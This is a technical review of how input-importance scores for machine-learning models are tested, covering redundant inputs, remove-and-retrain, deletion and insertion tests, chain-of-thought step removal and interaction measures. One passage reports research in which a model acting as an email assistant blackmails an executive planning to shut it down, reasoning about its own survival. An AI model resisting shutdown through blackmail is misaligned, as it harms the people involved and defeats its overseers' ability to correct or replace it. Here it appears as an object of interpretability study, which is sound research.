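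### Whether the models really rely on different inputs

When two models yield different importance rankings for the same inputs, both rankings may be right. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ always match in the available data. One model uses only $x_1$, a second uses only $x_2$, and a third computes $x_1$ OR $x_2$. All three produce the same outputs on this data, but a faithful ranking should put $x_1$ first for the first model, put $x_2$ first for the second, and report a tie for the third. Telling the models apart by their outputs requires an example in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

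Caraker and colleagues accept this, writing that a ranking from a single model "is not wrong" but can't be expected to replicate. Ghorbani and colleagues say much the same about edited photographs. The gradients are correct for both versions, but the network's behavior changes abruptly between them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that reach the same prediction by relying on different inputs, and treats disagreement between their importance scores as evidence of it.

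Scores can also differ because of random sampling or the choice of baseline, which can make this evidence less reliable. Caraker and colleagues tested the effect of random sampling for neural networks on the cancer data. Scoring one fixed network 20 times with different random samples made 11% of pairs unstable, compared with 87% for 20 separately trained networks, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. For the shifted digits, however, all of the change came from the scoring method. Model behavior is stronger evidence than scores, and some of it also points to real differences between models. For example, some pixel subsets were enough for one image classifier but not for another of the same design.

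The objection is weaker when a single model relies on two inputs almost equally. If the model computes something close to an OR of the two inputs, their scores might be 0.301 and 0.299. Ranking the first input higher is faithful by the formal definition, but it exaggerates a tiny difference that the next training run may reverse.

Whether the disagreement matters also depends on what the ranking is for. Caraker and colleagues argue that using Shapley values to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for race or gender is "a coin flip" when the stand-in is correlated with a harmless input of similar importance. This is true before the model is trained. But two auditors who examined the one model that a bank actually uses, with the same method and settings, would get the same ranking because the model's weights are fixed. The ranking becomes unreliable when the bank retrains the model, or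 when an auditor examines a replica and assumes that the original works the same way.

Scientists are in a harder position, because they usually want to learn about the world rather than about one model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity disagree about which genes matter. A biologist who runs expensive experiments on the top ten genes from one model may be testing genes that ranked high only by an accident of training, even if the ranking describes that model perfectly. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over many models. This suits scientists better than auditors, who need to know what the model in use relies on, which an average can hide.

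## Taking inputs away and testing a ranking

Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and sufficient subsets all require running a model with some inputs removed. The usual tests of a ranking do too, because they remove the top-ranked inputs and check how far the output falls. The main objection to removing inputs is that the model never saw such incomplete examples in training, so its response to them may reveal little about how it handles normal ones.

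*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. When a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph were replaced with the average color, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still carried most of the information needed, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the images looking unfamiliar. If a scoring method had picked the removed pixels, an analyst might have taken the drop as proof that the ranking was good.

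### What each way of removing an input disturbs

There are several ways to take a word away from a language model, and each has side effects.

| Operation | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Delete the word | Later words move forward, and its two neighbors end up side by side |
| Replace it with a mask symbol | The model may never have learned what the symbol means for the task |
| Sample plausible replacements | The new words bring evidence of their own |
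| Set its embedding to zero | The model receives numbers that match no word |
| Block all attention to it | The other words take over its share of attention |
| Zero its stored keys and values | Its position still absorbs attention, and later words keep what they already took from it |

The last two operations look alike but differ in an important way. In a Transformer, each token draws on other tokens through attention, and the weight it gives to token $j$ is

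$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

where $s_j$ measures how well token $j$'s key matches what the current token is looking for. Zeroing a key makes $s_j$ equal to 0, but $e^0$ is 1, so the emptied position still gets some weight. If four other tokens also have scores of 0, each gets a weight of one fifth, and the last fifth goes to a position that contributes nothing. Blocking attention takes the position out of the sum, so the other four get a quarter each.

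Jiang and colleagues zeroed a word's keys and values instead of deleting the word, because deletion would shift the later positions and change the question the model was answering. They did this only after the model had read the prompt, so a small effect doesn't show that the word was unimportant.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared the first five operations on BERT and RoBERTa in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Each operation removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and therefore the same information, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to how much the altered text differed from the model's training data. Blocking attention and using the mask symbol lowered accuracy the least. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than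 mask symbols did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

Sampling replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operation, but the sampled text wasn't necessarily the least natural. If a language model fills the gap in "The film was ___" with "great", the sentence is normal but now contains evidence for the wrong label.

### Why unfamiliar inputs matter

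Hooker and colleagues argue that without retraining, one can't tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model there is nothing to separate, because removing the words changed the model's confidence and the score correctly describes that change. Training on such inputs would produce a different model.

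Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the scores don't mean what readers think. Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then scores "awful" by replacing it with the mask symbol. The model gives "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. No training example contained the symbol, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. If that output is 0.90 in one training run and 0.20 in another, "awful" scores 0.05 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Hase and colleagues call such scores socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

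Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, makes damaged inputs familiar to the model by adding a copy of every training text that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, with the original label. Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal operations almost disappeared.

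A model trained on random fragments learns to be unsure about "the", because that fragment comes from positive and negative reviews alike. It can stay confident about "dull", which comes mostly from negative reviews. This training therefore has some of the same effect as the entropy training that Feng and colleagues used, which teaches a model to be unsure about fragments, though the two may look like opposites.

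The training also changed the results of two common tests. Sufficiency is the confidence a model loses when it sees only the selected words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the confidence it loses when those words are removed, so higher is better. Hase and colleagues selected words by trying many random subsets and keeping the best. On SNLI, average sufficiency was −1.54 points for standard models, meaning they were slightly more confident with the fragments than with the full text. After Counterfactual Training it was 15.38. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the training lowered comprehensiveness from 55.78 points to 31.62. These scores make the standard models look easier to explain, which Hase and colleagues attribute to the models' erratic behavior on fragments. That behavior makes it easy to find a fragment that pushes confidence close to 0 or 1.

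The remedy works only for someone willing to use the retrained model. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in service, because the new scores would describe a different model.

### Removing inputs and training again

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the objection is a test called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Use the scoring method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
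2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them with the average color.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each damaged dataset and measure their accuracy.

If a ranking puts the informative pixels first, accuracy should fall quickly as the top-ranked pixels are removed. On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, gradients, integrated gradients and the related method guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. They were also no better than a simple edge filter that ignores the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine scores from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

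One problem is that ROAR tests new networks, not the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the test meaningful, and they support it with artificial data. Each example has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a\,z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and its label is whether $z$ is positive. The vector $a$ is nonzero for only four features, so only those four carry information about the label. The researchers deliberately ranked the other twelve first. Removing features in that order quickly damaged the original linear model, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve were gone.

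The formula suggests a different interpretation, in which the original model did rely on the twelve uninformative features. All 16 features contain the same noise, $\eta$, so the model can use those twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it from the four informative ones. If so, the damage from removing them without retraining was real. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore measures which features carry information that the rest of the data can't replace, and these may differ from the features the original model used.

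Redundancy widens this gap. Suppose two columns of a table always match and a model reads only the first. A faithful ranking puts the first column at the top and the second at the bottom. After the first is removed, a retrained model learns to use the second, so accuracy stays the same and the ranking looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole redundant set is gone, and they test several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden drop. But in this example, a faithful ranking would leave the second column in place until the end.

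Neighboring pixels in an image are partial copies of one another, so ROAR favors rankings that remove whole patches. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides evidence for this. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, accuracy didn't drop for integrated gradients and two other methods until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The paper's own method, InputIBA, did slightly worse than two methods with smoother heatmaps, but matched them once its heatmaps were smoothed. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the improvement probably came from removing neighboring pixels together. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) recommends reporting how sharply a heatmap varies alongside its ROAR score.

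Rong and colleagues showed that the positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the class, which helps a retrained network stay accurate. Random removal doesn't reveal the class, so a method that does worse than random on ROAR may still have found pixels that mattered to the original network.

ROAR also gives its results for a dataset as a whole. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR shows which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones matter to a particular prediction.

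Salih and colleagues use the same procedure to look for redundancy. According to DFKI, a German AI research center, they remove the most important feature, retrain the model, and check how far the ranks of the other features shift. A large shift suggests that the model now relies on features that were redundant with the removed one. DFKI treats such a shift as a weakness of the scoring method, but the retrained model may depend on different features, in which case a faithful ranking should shift.

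### Deletion and insertion tests

The more common tests, which also take less compute, keep the original model. In the deletion test, an analyst removes inputs from the highest-ranked to the lowest and records the output after each step. In the insertion test, the analyst starts from a blank input and adds the inputs in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. Analysts usually summarize each test by the area under its curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

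The model $0.6\,(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ shows how redundancy affects these tests. Every order of the three inputs starts and ends at the same output values, so only the two values in between can differ.

| Order | Output during deletion | Deletion total | Output during insertion | Insertion total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4, 1.0 | 1.4 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.0, 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 |
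| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1.0, 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6, 1.0 | 1.6 |

Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes nothing, so these three rows cover all six orders. The order $x_1, x_3, x_2$ is the best by insertion and the worst by deletion. Insertion measures how much of the output the top-ranked inputs produce alone, and $x_1$ and $x_3$ together produce all of it. Deletion measures how little the bottom-ranked inputs produce alone. Because $x_2$ is ranked last, it is still present when $x_1$ is removed, so the output doesn't change.

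Leave-one-out and Shapley values both rank $x_3$ first and tie $x_1$ and $x_2$, which gives the best deletion total. No method that treats identical inputs identically can get the best insertion total, because that requires ranking one copy above $x_3$ and the other below it. Even the best deletion order can't do the most damage possible at every step, because the most damaging single deletion is $x_3$ but the most damaging pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$.

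Real evaluations also disagree. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that ROAR, the related test ROAD, and the deletion and insertion tests often rank the same scoring methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, an absurd heatmap that Poppi and colleagues built to expose weak tests. Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing measures. The results also depend on how the analyst blanks out an input. Sarpong and Commey note that the insertion curve changes with the baseline and the deletion curve with the replacement value.

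A scoring method can also have an unfair advantage if it removes inputs in the same way as the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) runs deletion and insertion tests on language models, changing 5% of the tokens at each step. It argues that a method that scores tokens by zeroing them should in theory do best when the test measures changes in probability, because both measure the same thing. It instead counts how often the model's answer changes, which it notes may weaken the advantage. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains its scoring method directly on the deletion and insertion tests, so its results on them are not independent evidence that its rankings are faithful.

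Researchers still use both tests widely. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (November 2026), a paper on image heatmaps, uses them as its measures of faithfulness but interprets the results cautiously because the model has never seen inputs altered this way.

### Reasoning steps that the model writes again

Researchers also delete steps from a model's chain of thought, one at a time, to see which ones its answer depends on. The results suggest that the answer depends on very few. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that more than 90% of steps could be removed individually without changing the answer, for all four models tested and at every level of difficulty.

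That doesn't mean the model could do without 90% of its reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that if a chain contains $k$ independent lines of reasoning, each enough for the answer, removing one step disrupts at most one of them. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) removed steps cumulatively for as long as the model still usually reached the right answer. It used only problems that the models couldn't reliably solve without reasoning, and first cut each chain off at the point where it was already enough for the answer. When steps were ranked by gradients, between 18% and 31% of this shortened chain remained on average, depending on the model and dataset.

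Removing steps in random order worked almost as well as using the gradient ranking. It left 22% to 33% of the steps, and in one of ten comparisons it left fewer than the gradient ranking did. A ranking by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, left more steps than random order in all ten. The success of random deletion suggests that many chains contain several short subsets of steps that are each sufficient.

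These tests either require the model to answer immediately or leave the later steps in place. If the model instead continues reasoning from the gap, it may write the missing step again, whereas a passage deleted from a prompt stays deleted.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model continue many times. They studied 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only those whose replacement sentence $T$ had a different meaning, judged by the similarity of the two sentences' embeddings. The counterfactual importance of $S$ is

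$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr],$$

where $A$ is the final answer with $S$ and $A'$ the final answer with a different sentence in its place. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they diverge.

The choice of measure changed which sentences looked important. Calculations had the largest effect when the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. When they let it continue, planning sentences and expressions of doubt, such as decisions to backtrack, mattered more than calculations. One likely reason is that once the model has a plan, it will do the calculation anyway.

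Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence, while keeping the text fixed. The results had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects. The correlation is still too weak for one method to substitute for the other.

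Their filter checks only the sentence that directly replaces $S$, so the same idea can return several sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds of resampling needed to remove its idea. They resample from the sentence, find the closest match in the new text, resample again from there, and stop when no close match appears. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

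They applied both measures to a test scenario in which a model works as an email assistant and the emails show that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. All the chains they studied ended in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences had more influence. Every type of sentence had been roughly equally important under the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*.

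The result for plans follows partly from how the measure is defined. A model that never again writes anything like a plan to blackmail someone is unlikely to blackmail them, whatever the original sentence contributed. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because the model could stop writing sentences about self-preservation and still blackmail the executive.

Macar and colleagues also found that, in the blackmail scenario, edits worked better if the model could plausibly have written them. Inserting handwritten doubts or ethical concerns barely changed the rate of blackmail, while similar sentences sampled from the model itself sometimes eliminated it. The model ignored 11.4% of the sampled sentences and 24.5% of the handwritten ones. In mathematics the pattern reversed, and the model ignored 32.3% of the sampled sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones.

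Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, raise two objections to the measures in *Thought Anchors*. KL divergence doesn't show whether a step made the final answer more or less likely, and when a model nearly always writes the same next step, few different replacements are left to compare. They use a step's advantage instead,

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from the text $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is the same probability after step $a$ is added. They estimated each value from 50 continuations and called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1, with allowance for sampling noise.

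For a small Qwen3 model with its extended thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set were consequential. Steps with similar wording could have very different effects. In one solution, a general remark about a possible error had no effect, while a later remark about the coordinates of one point raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Of the language models asked to pick out consequential steps from the text, the best achieved only a ninth of the highest score possible given sampling noise.

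A step with no advantage may still be logically necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a Boolean expression, where a capable model will work out each part when it needs to. Adding one of those results to the text hardly changes the chance of success, because the model would have produced it anyway. Advantage measures what a step adds to the model's expected behavior, so, like leave-one-out scores, it can miss a step's importance when something else can supply the same information.

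Two other papers try to avoid regeneration. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) keeps the original text and measures how each part affects the parts after it. Its method can also learn from removing several parts at once. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) scores steps by making targeted changes to the model's parameters, because a model may compensate for changes to the text. Training with these scores shortened responses by up to 62.0% and raised average accuracy by up to 8.4 points. However, the scores come from a model with altered parameters, which is again different from the original model.

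### Stating what a score explains

In May 2026, Nguyen proposed attaching an attribution contract to every importance score for a language model. The contract states the five choices behind the score: the model score being explained (such as a probability), what is held fixed, the output, the generating process and the eligible inputs. An input held fixed keeps its actual value and still affects the output but gets no credit. Three contracts cover common questions about models that generate text one token at a time.

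| Contract | Output to explain | Eligible inputs | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | One token | Prompt and earlier output | Nothing |
| Next token, prompt only | One token | Prompt | Earlier output |
| Whole answer | All the output | Prompt | The answer as written |

Nguyen tested how much these choices matter by computing integrated gradients for OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 factual questions. This model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Under the first contract, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total credit and the question 25%. The model generated that output in response to the question, so these shares don't show that the question mattered less. Nguyen calls concluding otherwise the self-attribution fallacy.

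The rankings of the prompt tokens under the first and second contracts had a rank correlation of 0.63, and they shared on average only 56% of their top five tokens. Changing the score from a token's probability to the logarithm of that probability had a similar effect. The correlation between those rankings was 0.47, although the two scores always rise and fall together.

The model's internal choices can also be held fixed. Integrated gradients should account for the whole change in output between the baseline and the real input. On this model, they missed a median of 47% of it even with 200 steps, because the choice of experts could switch suddenly between those two points. Holding that choice fixed reduced the error to 17%.

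Nguyen's rule for testing a ranking is to change only the eligible inputs, keep the fixed ones as they are, and measure the change in the stated score. For a whole answer, this means recalculating the probability of the original text, because letting the model write a new answer addresses a different question. Blocking attention to a reasoning step and resampling from it therefore belong to different contracts, which helps explain why their results correlate so weakly.

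Under the first contract, the rankings beat random orders on 91% of the target tokens in the deletion test and on 78% in the insertion test. The error in the total credit barely predicted how well a ranking did, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. A method can therefore fail to account for the full output and still produce a useful ranking. But beating a random order is a weak test, and the experiments cover only one scoring method and answers of at most 16 tokens.

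The contract's five parts don't include the value that replaces a removed input, although both tests depend on it. They also don't include a rule for when the tests conflict. In the three-input model, two analysts could agree on every part of the contract and still disagree about whether $x_1, x_3, x_2$ is the best order or the worst.

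## Reporting sets, ties and interactions instead of one ranking

A ranking of the inputs in $0.6\,(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ cannot show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable. An analyst can show this by listing the sets of inputs that are enough to determine the output, by scoring the redundant inputs as a group, or by measuring how pairs of inputs interact. An analyst can also leave inputs tied when retraining would reorder them. Each report loses something that a ranking provides, and some take far more computation.

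### Listing sufficient subsets

For the full output of 1, the model has two minimal sufficient subsets, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. The list shows that $x_3$ is necessary, because it is in both subsets, and that either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough to complete the set. It doesn't show how much each input contributes, and it depends on how close an output must be to 1 to count as the same.

| Output required | All minimal sufficient subsets | Result of a search for disjoint subsets |
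|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $\{x_1, x_3\}$, $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | Only one of the two |
| 0.6 | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ | Both |
| 0.4 | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ | All three |

With the threshold set at the full output, the disjoint search of Carter and colleagues stops after one subset, because the remaining copy produces an output of only 0.6. A model with no redundancy would also yield one subset. Repeating the search at a lower threshold finds the second copy, but $x_3$ then drops out of the list.

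A complete list of minimal sufficient subsets can be very long. Suppose an answer requires ten facts and the prompt states each one in two separate passages. Every minimal sufficient subset contains one passage for each fact, so the 20 passages yield $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets. In general, $k$ facts with $m$ copies each yield $m^k$ subsets. The maximum for 20 inputs is 184,756 subsets, which occurs when any ten inputs are enough and no nine are.

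A list of disjoint subsets can't contain more subsets than there are inputs, and in the ten-fact example it contains only two. Together they include all 20 passages, but they don't show that a mix of copies from both would also work. A logical formula such as "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and $x_3$" would show this. Ten such brackets joined by "and" could replace the 1,024 subsets, but someone would first have to work out which passages are copies.

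The disjoint search is practical for short texts. Finding each subset may take thousands of model runs, but Carter and colleagues point out that the runs within each step are independent, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel. A 200-word review then takes about 200 rounds of parallel runs per subset. Carter and colleagues also cluster the subsets from many inputs to find patterns that a model relies on in general.

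### Scoring redundant inputs as a group

If an analyst treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one input, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both assign 0.6 to the pair and 0.4 to $x_3$, so the ranking now matches the contributions. Plain gradients still assign zero to the pair, because the output is flat when both copies are present.

Grouping also saves computation. Exact Shapley values take 1,048,576 model runs for 20 separate passages but only 256 for eight groups. But a group's score doesn't show how its members work together. The pair would also score 0.6 if the model needed both inputs, as in $0.6\,(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$.

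The choice of groups can change which one ranks first. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ come from the same document and $x_1$ comes from another.

| Grouping | Shapley values | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | $x_3$ |
| By fact | $\{x_1, x_2\}$: 0.6, $x_3$: 0.4 | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ |
| By document | $x_1$: 0.3, $\{x_2, x_3\}$: 0.7 | $\{x_2, x_3\}$ |

All three rows are correct, but they suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know which fact mattered should group by fact, and someone who pays publishers should group by document. Sengupta and colleagues divide prompts by function into instruction lines, the user's question and retrieved passages. These units are easy to identify, but two passages that repeat each other still count as separate units.

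For tables, Caraker and colleagues group columns whose correlation is above 0.5 in absolute value. The analyst doesn't have to judge what the columns mean, but the rule can produce inconsistent groups. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, A and C may still be uncorrelated. The analyst must then either put unrelated columns in one group or decide where B belongs. Correlation also describes only the data, and a model may treat two correlated columns very differently.

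Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total score, with a warning that the order within the group is unstable. Adding up the members' scores takes almost no extra computation, but the total can differ from the score the group gets when it is treated as a single input. In the spam filter, the scores for "claim" and "click" add up to 1/3, but the pair scores 1/2 as a single input.

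### Leaving unstable pairs tied

No ranking of correlated inputs can be complete, stable and faithful to every retrained model, so Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), averages scores over many models and allows ties:

1. Train $M$ models on the same task with different random seeds.
2. For each model, compute every input's average absolute Shapley value over the test examples.
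3. Average these scores over the models.
4. For each pair of inputs, test whether the difference between their averages is larger than chance would explain. If it isn't, report a tie.

The test in step 4 uses the statistic

$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference between the two inputs' scores and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. A value below 1.96 means a tie.

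Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, describe a more elaborate version. It trains 200 boosted-tree models with random settings, discards the less accurate ones, and keeps up to 30 that differ most in how they use the columns. Much of the benefit comes from averaging independent models. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, both the elaborate version and plain retraining had a stability score of about 0.98. The usual single best model scored 0.958, and one very large model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938. On the breast cancer data, the elaborate version scored 0.925, plain retraining about 0.86, and the single best model 0.376.

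To limit computation, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and training up to 25 only if some pairs remain doubtful. They estimate this takes about 12 models on average. For tree models, they also offer a screen that needs only one trained model and uses how often its trees split on each column. On the cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs. If the screen flags nothing, that is therefore weak evidence of stability, although their workflow accepts it as sufficient.

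According to the paper's summary, averaging 25 or more models brings the flip rate, the share of comparisons in which two inputs swap places, below 1%. That figure comes from synthetic data. In another of the paper's synthetic experiments, averaging 25 models lowered the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. On the cancer data, the most unstable pair still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models. The rate was zero with 50, but the study had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 probably used the same ones.

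The paper's own formula suggests that this pair needs many more. For a flip rate of 5%, the required number of models is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true average difference between the scores and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models. This gives about 120 for the cancer pair. For perfect twins, $\Delta$ is zero and no number is enough. Their averages get closer as $M$ grows, but which one is higher remains a matter of chance, so the only stable report is a tie.

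A pair that passes the test can still flip often when someone retrains a single model. If $Z$ is 1.96 with 25 models, the average difference is only 0.39 standard deviations, and about 35% of single models reverse the usual order. The paper's claim that pairs above the threshold flip at most 2.5% of the time is true only of averages over 25 models.

The average may not resemble any one model. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ always match in the training data. Half of the retrained models learn $0.5x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.4x_3$, and the other half learn the same formula with $x_1$ and $x_2$ swapped. The average scores are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With 25 models split almost evenly, DASH would tie $x_1$ and $x_2$ and put $x_3$ first, with a $Z$ of about 2.5, even though $x_3$ is second in every model. Ties remove the arbitrary order between the copies, but each copy still gets only half of their combined credit.

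DASH therefore describes a family of models, not the one in use. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that people debugging a deployed model report that model's own scores with a warning about instability. Retraining a large language model 25 times is also impractical, and an outside auditor can't do it at all. A developer could fine-tune one pretrained model with several seeds, but this would miss any variation from pretraining.

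DFKI describes another approach, the Modified Informative Position, which Salih and colleagues designed to keep rankings steadier in their remove-and-retrain test.

### Measuring how two inputs interact

Redundancy and joint necessity can produce identical Shapley values, but a model's outputs for all four combinations of two inputs can tell them apart. Let $f(10)$ be the output with only the first input present, and so on. The second difference is

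$$f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00).$$

It measures how much the two inputs do together beyond the sum of what each does alone.

| Model | $f(00)$ | $f(10)$ | $f(01)$ | $f(11)$ | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ AND NOT $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
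| Minus ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The sign separates OR from AND, but the last two rows show that it doesn't always identify redundancy. In the fourth row, the second input cancels the first, which gives the same −1 as an OR. In the last row, either input is enough to lower the output, so the two are redundant, but the sign is positive. The sign is reliable only when each input raises the output alone and neither cancels the other. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) avoids the cancellation problem by scoring redundancy separately. Its redundancy score is high when an input gives strong evidence alone and the pair's joint effect is close to that of the stronger input.

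With more than two inputs, the second difference can depend on which others are present. For inputs $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of other inputs, it becomes

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = u(T \cup \{i,j\}) - u(T \cup \{i\}) - u(T \cup \{j\}) + u(T),$$

where $u$ is again the model's output from a subset of the inputs. An interaction index averages this over all possible sets $T$. The Banzhaf interaction index gives each set the same weight, while the Shapley interaction index gives each size of set the same total weight.

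In the three-input model, both indices are −0.6 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and zero for the other two pairs. The calculation takes eight model runs, one for each subset of the inputs. The number of runs doubles with each extra input and passes 33 million at 25 inputs. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested every subset for up to 25 inputs.

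Averaging over sets is necessary because a third copy can hide the redundancy of the other two. In $x_1$ OR $x_2$ OR $x_3$, the second difference for any pair is zero while the third input is present. But the average also shrinks toward zero as the number of copies grows. With ten copies, a pair has a nonzero second difference only when the other eight are absent, so its Shapley interaction index is −1/9 and its Banzhaf interaction index is −1/256. An analyst who looks only for strong pairwise interactions may therefore miss the most redundant fact in a prompt.

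The definition extends to three or more inputs by alternately adding and subtracting the outputs for all their subsets, but the sign is then harder to interpret. For example, with three inputs, an OR and an AND both give +1.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* by using two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction contributes only when all its words are present, and an OR interaction contributes when at least one is. They write a language model's score for its next token as a sum of both kinds, so the three-input model needs only an OR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, worth 0.6, and a term for $x_3$, worth 0.4. An OR of ten copies takes one term, but would take 1,023 with AND interactions alone.

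Typical prompts gave 50 to 150 interactions. In one prompt, having either "fly" or "airspace" present lowered the score of the next word "rules" by 0.53, which is a real example of the last row in the table. The AND and OR labels are not unique, because AND interactions alone can reproduce any set of outputs. The method chooses a mixture of the two that needs few terms, so calling inputs "redundant" here partly means that an OR describes their effect in fewer terms.

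A few interactions seem to capture most of a model's behavior. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), Lou and colleagues found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced a language model's outputs over all masked versions of an input. When they compared different models on the same prompts, the interactions that two models shared tended to involve fewer words than the unshared ones and accounted for most of the output. The unshared interactions largely canceled out. Simple interactions may therefore be more stable across models than complicated ones.

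### Finding interactions in long prompts

A prompt of 100 words has about 79 million possible interactions of up to five words, too many to test. Recent methods assume that only a few of them matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with around 20 for earlier interaction methods.

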